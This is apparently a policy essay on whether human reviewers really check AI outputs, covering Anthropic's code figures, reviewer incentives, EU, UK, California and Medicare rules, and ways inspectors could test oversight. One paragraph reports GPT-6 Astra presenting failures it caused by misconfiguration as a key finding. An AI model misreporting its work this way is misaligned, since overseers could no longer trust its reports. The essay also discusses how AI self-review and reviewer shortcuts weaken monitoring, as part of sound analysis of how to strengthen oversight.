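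Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September (LeMagIT, *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude*, 2026).

That figure measures Claude's share of the accepted code, not how often engineers accept its changes. Suppose all changes are the same size and Claude proposes 1,000 of them. Its share is 91% whether engineers reject 400 and write 60 changes themselves, or reject 10 and write 99. The figure would be more informative if Anthropic also published how many changes its engineers rejected and how many defects they missed.

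The amount of code is a more direct reason for concern. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, 2026) reports from the same filing that daily code contributed per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times its 2024 level. If a colleague needed half an hour to read one engineer's daily code in 2024, reading a day's code at the same speed would now take more than 22 hours. Much of the new code may be tests or repetitive material that needs little attention, but people must still be reading faster, reading only parts of it or leaving much of the checking to software.

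The choice of score matters because some errors look like good work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A reviewer could have spotted the mistake by checking the settings, but might have found the conclusions interesting if they read nothing else. In an AI laboratory, an error like that could affect which model the company decides to train next.

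If another copy of the model does the review, self-preference is again a problem, because the copy may too readily approve code that resembles its own. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who uses auto mode for all his coding, often in three or four sessions at once. When Claude reviews a pull request for him, he switches back to interactive mode and checks the result himself, because the work affects other teams.

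Companies can also create pressure to approve code by counting output. Anthropic promotes auto mode partly by reporting that Team and Enterprise customers who adopted it produce about 25% more pull requests. A company that rated reviewers on how many of those requests they completed would be scoring them on agreement, because sending a request back would delay its completion. Such a score would be much like Australia's target for debt notices. Anthropic's figure measures its customers' output and is not evidence that anyone's pay depends on it.

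Epoch partly automated one of its own tasks, making basic charts, only after tests showed that Claude Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time. On the other tasks, the best models met 65% of the requirements on average, and Hong and colleagues say that a person still has to find and fix each mistake. A laboratory could likewise measure code defects separately for each kind of change and keep its engineers' time for the kinds where Claude still makes serious mistakes.

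### What laboratories could publish

Anthropic had a commercial reason to publish its testers' low catch rate, because it was offering software to replace human approvals. A laboratory that relied on its own engineers' reviews to show that a model was safe would have a reason to keep a similar result private.

*System cards*, the documents that laboratories release with new models, mostly describe tests of the model. If a system card or a risk report lists human review among the safeguards, readers need to know how well the reviewers perform. For code, the laboratory could plant defects in pull requests and publish the reviewers' catch rate for each kind of defect, along with how often they wrongly override the model.

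A laboratory should report its reviewers' workload alongside their test results. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on, so testing reviewers only at the start of the day would overstate their catch rate. The laboratory could report how much each person reviews per hour and what share of their decisions are too fast for a real review. It should also report the share of model output that no person reviews, such as the commands that Claude Code's users never saw.

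A laboratory might object that publishing catch rates would help an attacker or a dishonest employee find the weakest check. It could reduce that risk by publishing the rates but not the planted errors, and by waiting until it had fixed the worst gaps. The harder problem is that a laboratory chooses its own test and could plant only obvious errors. The results would be more believable if outsiders chose some of the planted errors.

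Finally, a laboratory could publish every measure that affects its reviewers' pay, bonuses or chances of keeping their jobs. This should include measures used by contractors. Many of the people who rate Google's models work for companies such as GlobalLogic. If a laboratory reported only on its own staff, it could truthfully say that it sets them no agreement target even if a contractor had set one for the raters.

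## What laws require and what regulators could inspect

Most employers, including AI laboratories, can keep their reviewers' catch rates private. A regulator can often demand records, but the laws it enforces mostly concern whether a reviewer is present, trained and free to change the output. Very few mention how the employer pays or rates the reviewer.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act distinguishes between *providers*, which develop an AI system and put it on the market, and *deployers*, which use it. Both have extra duties if the system is *high-risk*, a category that includes many systems used in hiring, credit scoring, education, public services and medicine.

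Article 14 sets out the provider's duties, and the European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as amended in July 2026. A provider must design the system so that reviewers can understand its limits, interpret its output, override that output "in any particular situation", stop the system and remain aware of automation bias.

A 15% override cap like Virginia's seems to conflict with those words, because a reviewer who has reached the cap can't override the next output, however wrong it is. But Article 14 covers how the provider supplies the system, so a provider whose software has a working override button has probably complied, even if a customer's managers forbid staff to press it.

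The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the customer, as deployer, to give oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". An employer that bans overrides has arguably not given its reviewers authority. One that cuts their bonus for each override could reply that they still have the authority to override. A failure to give "necessary support" might be a stronger argument against such an employer, but the article doesn't define the phrase, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources.

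Awareness of automation bias would not stop a reviewer who knows that an output is wrong from accepting it to protect a bonus. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* also points to an uneven division of responsibility. The provider has to make awareness possible, but the deployer sets the workload and the targets.

The two articles leave one indirect way to regulate reviewers' incentives. A provider can specify oversight measures for its customers to carry out, and those customers, as deployers, must follow the instructions for use. If the instructions for a hiring tool prohibited rating staff on their agreement with it, a customer that rated them that way would be violating the instructions. But a provider has little commercial reason to add this condition, since customers could buy a rival tool without it.

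For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two people must separately confirm each match before the deployer acts on it. National or EU law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities. If both people are scored on how often they agree with the system, they have the same reason to confirm a false match, and the second check will add less protection than it seems to.

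*Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (Data Protection Report, 2026) explains that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, deployers can't avoid the high-risk rules by adding a human reviewer to a system that would be high-risk without one.

### Postponed dates and unfinished standards

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An amendment adopted in 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives a delay in writing technical standards as one reason. A high-risk system that conforms to an official standard is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act that the standard covers, so the wording of the standards may matter as much as the Act itself. By October 2026, only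 the standard on quality management had been published.

The standard on human oversight is still a draft. The German standards body DIN published it in August as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and took comments until 7 October. It has a clause on testing for automation bias and another on the independence of people who check biometric matches. None of its headings mentions pay, targets or performance ratings.

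A non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), already recommends a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs to test whether staff notice. In one example, the system proposes an unsuitable insulin dose, and the doctor has to reject it and enter the right one. The guide restricts the mode to test environments because it could cause a real mistake in live use. That precaution is sensible for insulin, but staff will probably be more careful in a training session than when they are busy with live work, and their bonuses are unlikely to depend on how they respond in training.

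AESIA, Spain's AI regulator, recommends recording both what the system proposed and what the person decided. An inspector could calculate an override rate from such a log. Article 26 of the EU AI Act only requires deployers to keep the logs that the system generates automatically, for at least six months. Those logs may leave out a decision that the reviewer enters in other software. If an agency refuses someone a benefit in January and that person wins an appeal in September, the agency may have deleted the log in July.

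Some deployers, including public bodies, will also have to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before using it and send the results to the authority that enforces the Act. In November 2026 the Commission published a draft questionnaire for this assessment and is taking comments until 15 January 2027 (European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). The assessment has to describe the human oversight, so the Commission could add a question about whether any measure that affects reviewers' pay, rating or discipline improves when they agree with the system. A deployer could lie, but the regulator would have a written record of the false answer.

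### When a reviewed decision still counts as automated

Human review is a duty under the AI Act, but it can also let an organisation avoid a restriction in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The article gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions for some contracts, laws and explicit consent. If a person reviews the model's output before the organisation decides, the article may not apply, so the organisation has a reason to hire reviewers who change nothing.

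European data protection authorities anticipated this in guidelines they revised in 2018. Organisations can't avoid the article by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice extended the article to companies that only supply a score. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a bank a score for a woman whose loan application the bank then refused. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The court reasoned that people would otherwise have no effective protection, because the bank might not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

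The SCHUFA test is about influence, and an agreement rate is poor evidence of that. The radiologists who read knee scans in an earlier example agreed with an AI 71% of the time, though its advice had almost no effect on their answers. A bank that investigated every applicant thoroughly might likewise agree with most of SCHUFA's scores. To find out how strongly the bank relied on the scores, a court would need to know what its staff would have decided without them. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal, which suggests strong reliance but doesn't prove it.

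The Amsterdam Court of Appeal looked more directly at reviewers in April 2023. Uber had closed drivers' accounts after its software detected possible fraud, and said that employees on its risk team had made the decisions. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court held that Uber hadn't shown that the employees' role was much more than symbolic. Uber therefore needed evidence of what its reviewers did, beyond their job title. Neither this ruling nor SCHUFA depended on what reviewers stood to gain or lose by disagreeing.

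Nominal oversight can now be expensive. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) connects an €825 million fine against Uber with Article 22. The EDPS, which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, suggests that employers whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations should presume that the system is deciding by itself and design the oversight accordingly.

### British and Dutch guidance

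Britain's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The new provisions took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

An organisation whose reviewers fail this test now faces milder consequences in most cases. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* quotes the ICO as describing a change from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". An employer can admit that software makes its decisions if it tells people and lets them contest the result before a human. It then has less reason to pretend that someone checked each case. But the protection depends on people complaining, and appeal figures for nursing home patients and Facebook users suggest that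 many won't.

The ICO opened its consultation on new guidance in March 2026. Its draft impact assessment, ICO (2026), found evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The regulator still called its guidance on automated decisions "forthcoming" in *AdTech 3.0* (2026) that November. Ministers needn't wait for the guidance, because the 2025 Act lets them make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement. They could, for example, exclude review by anyone whose employer caps overrides.

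The Dutch data protection authority has paid more attention to reviewers' working conditions. In guidance it put out for consultation in March 2025, it warned that time pressure or unclear information on the screen can influence a reviewer's decision. An inspector who followed this guidance would have to watch reviewers work as well as read their job descriptions. But such guidance explains how the authority interprets the GDPR and doesn't create a separate ban on quotas or agreement scores.

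### California and Medicare

California's privacy agency completed its rules on automated decision-making technology in 2025. Businesses that already use the technology for significant decisions, such as those about jobs, loans or housing, have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules apply when the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision.

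A reviewer who clicks "accept" without opening the file fails the second condition. But a reviewer who reads the file carefully, sees that the model is wrong and accepts its answer to keep a bonus could meet all three. The business could then treat the decision as human, although its bonus scheme had removed the benefit of human review.

Since January 2024, Medicare has required private plans to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances, including their history and doctors' recommendations. A physician or another suitably qualified professional must review any denial based on medical necessity. In February 2024, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, told plans that they could use software to predict a patient's length of stay but couldn't end payment because of the prediction alone.

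CMS's statement addresses the central allegation against NaviHealth, but it does not necessarily rule out giving case managers a target for staying close to predicted lengths of stay. The file may look compliant if the physician who signs the denial cites the patient's records, even if the target prompted the case manager's referral.

CMS said it would audit plans' compliance with the coverage rules in 2024. In April 2025, it chose not to adopt further rules on AI that it had proposed the previous year. The Senate inquiry into nursing home denials had recommended rules to stop predictive software from having undue influence on human reviewers. To enforce such rules, regulators would need a way to measure undue influence, and a list of the physicians who signed denials wouldn't provide one.

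### Two laws that reach pay or discipline

Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes, already regulates the pay of people who review care. When a state hires a private plan to run Medicaid coverage, the contract must say that reviewers' pay will not be structured to encourage them to deny, limit or end medically necessary services. The rule predates current AI tools and applies whether or not reviewers use software. But it covers only incentives to deny or reduce care, so it wouldn't stop a plan from rewarding agreement with a model that approved too much. It also covers only pay, so it wouldn't stop a manager from pressuring a reviewer in a meeting.

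The EU's 2024 directive on platform work requires that people who oversee automated decisions at companies such as Uber have the authority to override them. It also requires that they be protected from dismissal, disciplinary measures and "other adverse treatment" for doing their job. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put this into national law.

The directive comes closest to addressing agreement scores, though only for platform companies. A reviewer fired for overriding the model too often would have a clear complaint. It's less clear whether a smaller bonus counts as adverse treatment, especially if the company calls it a reward the reviewer didn't earn. Courts will have to decide that. A reviewer who never overrides the model, to avoid trouble, will have no punishment to complain about.

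### Green's objection to human-oversight rules

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and argued that they can do harm. Green argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight the policies expect, because they defer to bad recommendations, override good ones and struggle to judge an algorithm's quality. He argues that the policies still make governments more comfortable about adopting flawed tools, since everyone can point to a person who is supposed to catch the errors. When something goes wrong, that person may also take the blame instead of the agency or the company that sold the tool.

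The EDPS publication gives a supporting example, IBM's Watson for Oncology, which was designed to recommend cancer treatments and made some unsafe recommendations. According to the EDPS, its suppliers relied on oncologists to catch the mistakes, but many doctors lacked the time to challenge the system or didn't understand it well enough to do so.

Green proposes that, before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and give evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. The public could then review the agency's proposal and reject it.

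One reply is that people aren't as helpless as Green's first claim suggests. Child protection screeners in Allegheny County were less likely to follow scores distorted by a technical fault, even though nobody had told them about it. Oversight can therefore catch some errors, but that isn't a reason to presume it does so elsewhere. Anthropic's testers, for example, approved 86% of the dangerous commands they saw.

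Johann Laux (2023) accepts much of the pessimism about individual reviewers and proposes institutional safeguards in response. As the EDPS summarises the proposal, organisations should assume that overseers may be mistaken, biased or self-interested. They should rotate people through oversight roles, have several people share decisions, allow challenges in court and publish the results of tests of human oversight. The proposal extends Green's position more than it rebuts it. It would help with the problem of agreement scores only if the people who rotate in aren't given the same target.

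Others defend human involvement on grounds besides accuracy. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, list roles a person can play, such as protecting the dignity of the people affected, giving reasons for a decision or slowing a process down. Someone about to lose a benefit may reasonably want to explain their situation to a human, even if that doesn't reduce mistakes. An agency that keeps reviewers for this reason should say so, and shouldn't also cite the reviewers as proof that its tool is safe.

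Green's second claim seems right about any law that checks only whether a qualified reviewer exists. It is less convincing about a law that requires evidence of results, which Green also wants. But evidence gathered before adoption can go out of date. Suppose an agency shows that its reviewers catch 60% of errors, wins approval, and a year later starts rating them on agreement with the model. The personnel department has then weakened the safeguard that the public approved. Approval should lapse, or at least require a new test, when an agency changes how it rates its reviewers.

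### Documents, interviews and tests

An inspector should request documents first, before managers know which practices are under suspicion. The request should cover job goals, bonus rules, scorecards, promotion criteria, disciplinary records and the reports that managers see, including contractors' versions of all of these. The inspector should look for any number that improves when a reviewer agrees with the model or worsens when the reviewer disagrees. A request only for "override targets" would miss a target like Robodebt's, which counted debt notices.

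The inspector could next check the override log. According to the EDPS, an outside audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that estimates the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. That figure doesn't show whether the officers were catching errors. The inspector can learn more by comparing the log with the documents. If override rates dropped in the month when a new bonus began, and the model hadn't improved, the bonus is a likely cause.

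Interviews can uncover unwritten rules. The inspector, not the manager, should choose whom to interview, and should include former staff and people with both high and low override rates. "What happened the last time you rejected a recommendation?" is a better question than "Are you free to reject recommendations?", which invites a yes. In an office with four reviewers, a manager could easily guess who had complained, so the inspector may need to combine findings from several offices.

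The inspector can then measure the catch rate by planting errors or by having independent experts decide finished cases again. Appeals are useful mainly as a check on these results. If reviewers caught most of the planted errors, but many successful appeals concern medical letters that the model had ignored, the test probably left out that kind of error.

Suppose a benefits agency's model recommends 5,000 refusals. Reviewers override 100 of them and send out the other 4,900. Of the people refused, 200 appeal and 120 win, so the agency can truthfully report that it reversed 2.4% of its refusals on appeal. An inspector then has experts decide 300 of the 4,700 unappealed cases again, without seeing the earlier answer, and they find that 45 refusals (15%) were wrong. That suggests about 705 wrong refusals among people who never appealed, in addition to the 120 who won. Even if all 100 overrides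 were right, the reviewers caught only 100 of the model's roughly 925 wrong refusals, or 11%. Allowing for the size of the sample, the true figure under that assumption is probably between 9% and 13%.

### Which powers exist

Regulators already have most of the powers needed to collect the records. Their powers to test the people are much weaker.

| Step | Existing power | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
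| Get job goals and bonus rules | GDPR authorities can order organisations to provide information they need; deployers must cooperate with AI Act authorities | A general duty to disclose how employers rate reviewers |
| Get override logs | Deployers must keep automatic logs for at least six months once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply | A clear duty to record the reviewer's own decision and keep it until appeals end |
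| Interview reviewers | Britain's 2025 Act lets the regulator require current and former staff to attend an interview if it suspects a breach | An explicit power in the GDPR to compel interviews, so practice depends on national law |
| Plant errors | AI Act authorities can arrange technical tests of high-risk systems in some cases | A clear power to test staff with false outputs in a live queue |
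| Compare results with appeals | GDPR authorities can obtain the personal data they need for an investigation | A duty to link each appeal to the model's original recommendation |

Data protection authorities can use these powers only for data protection questions. If an employer admits that a decision is automated and has a legal basis for it, the quality of an earlier review may fall outside the case. The agency that runs Medicare can audit the plans it pays, but it would check them against coverage rules that contain nothing about agreement targets.

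Inspectors can check human oversight even though they lack the power to plant errors in the model's output. They could send in invented applications, but could not control whether the model got them wrong. Altering the model's output would need the employer's help and strong safeguards. Legislators could require employers to run tests with planted errors that the regulator chooses. Until they do, an inspector can have experts decide a random sample of finished cases afresh, which needs only records and people qualified to judge them. Langer and colleagues describe empirical tests of oversight as resource-intensive, so a regulator would probably have to save them for systems that can do serious harm.

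### Why a minimum override rate would fail

A regulator without the money for such tests might prefer a simple rule, such as requiring reviewers to override at least 5% of outputs. Like Virginia's cap, this rule would be easy to enforce but would not measure whether the overrides were right.

Reviewers who had accepted everything could comply by overriding one case in twenty at random. If the model is wrong 10% of the time, their decisions would then be worse than the model's alone, as Team B's were.

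With a more accurate model, the rule would cause errors even if the reviewers were perfect. If the model is wrong 1% of the time, perfect reviewers would override that 1% and then have to override another 4% of outputs that they knew were correct. The final decisions would be wrong four times as often as the model's outputs.

Reviewers who didn't want to hurt anyone would look for overrides that made no difference. They might change a recommended meeting from Tuesday to Wednesday, or reject an output and enter the same decision by hand. An employer could also have the software add an absurd recommendation to every twentieth case. Staff would reject them all, the log would show a 5% override rate, and every ordinary error could still get through.

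A very low override rate is still a good reason to inspect an employer whose model is known to make mistakes. But if the regulator announced the rate that would trigger an inspection, employers would aim for a rate just above it. The regulator should keep the threshold secret and also inspect some employers at random, whatever their override rates.
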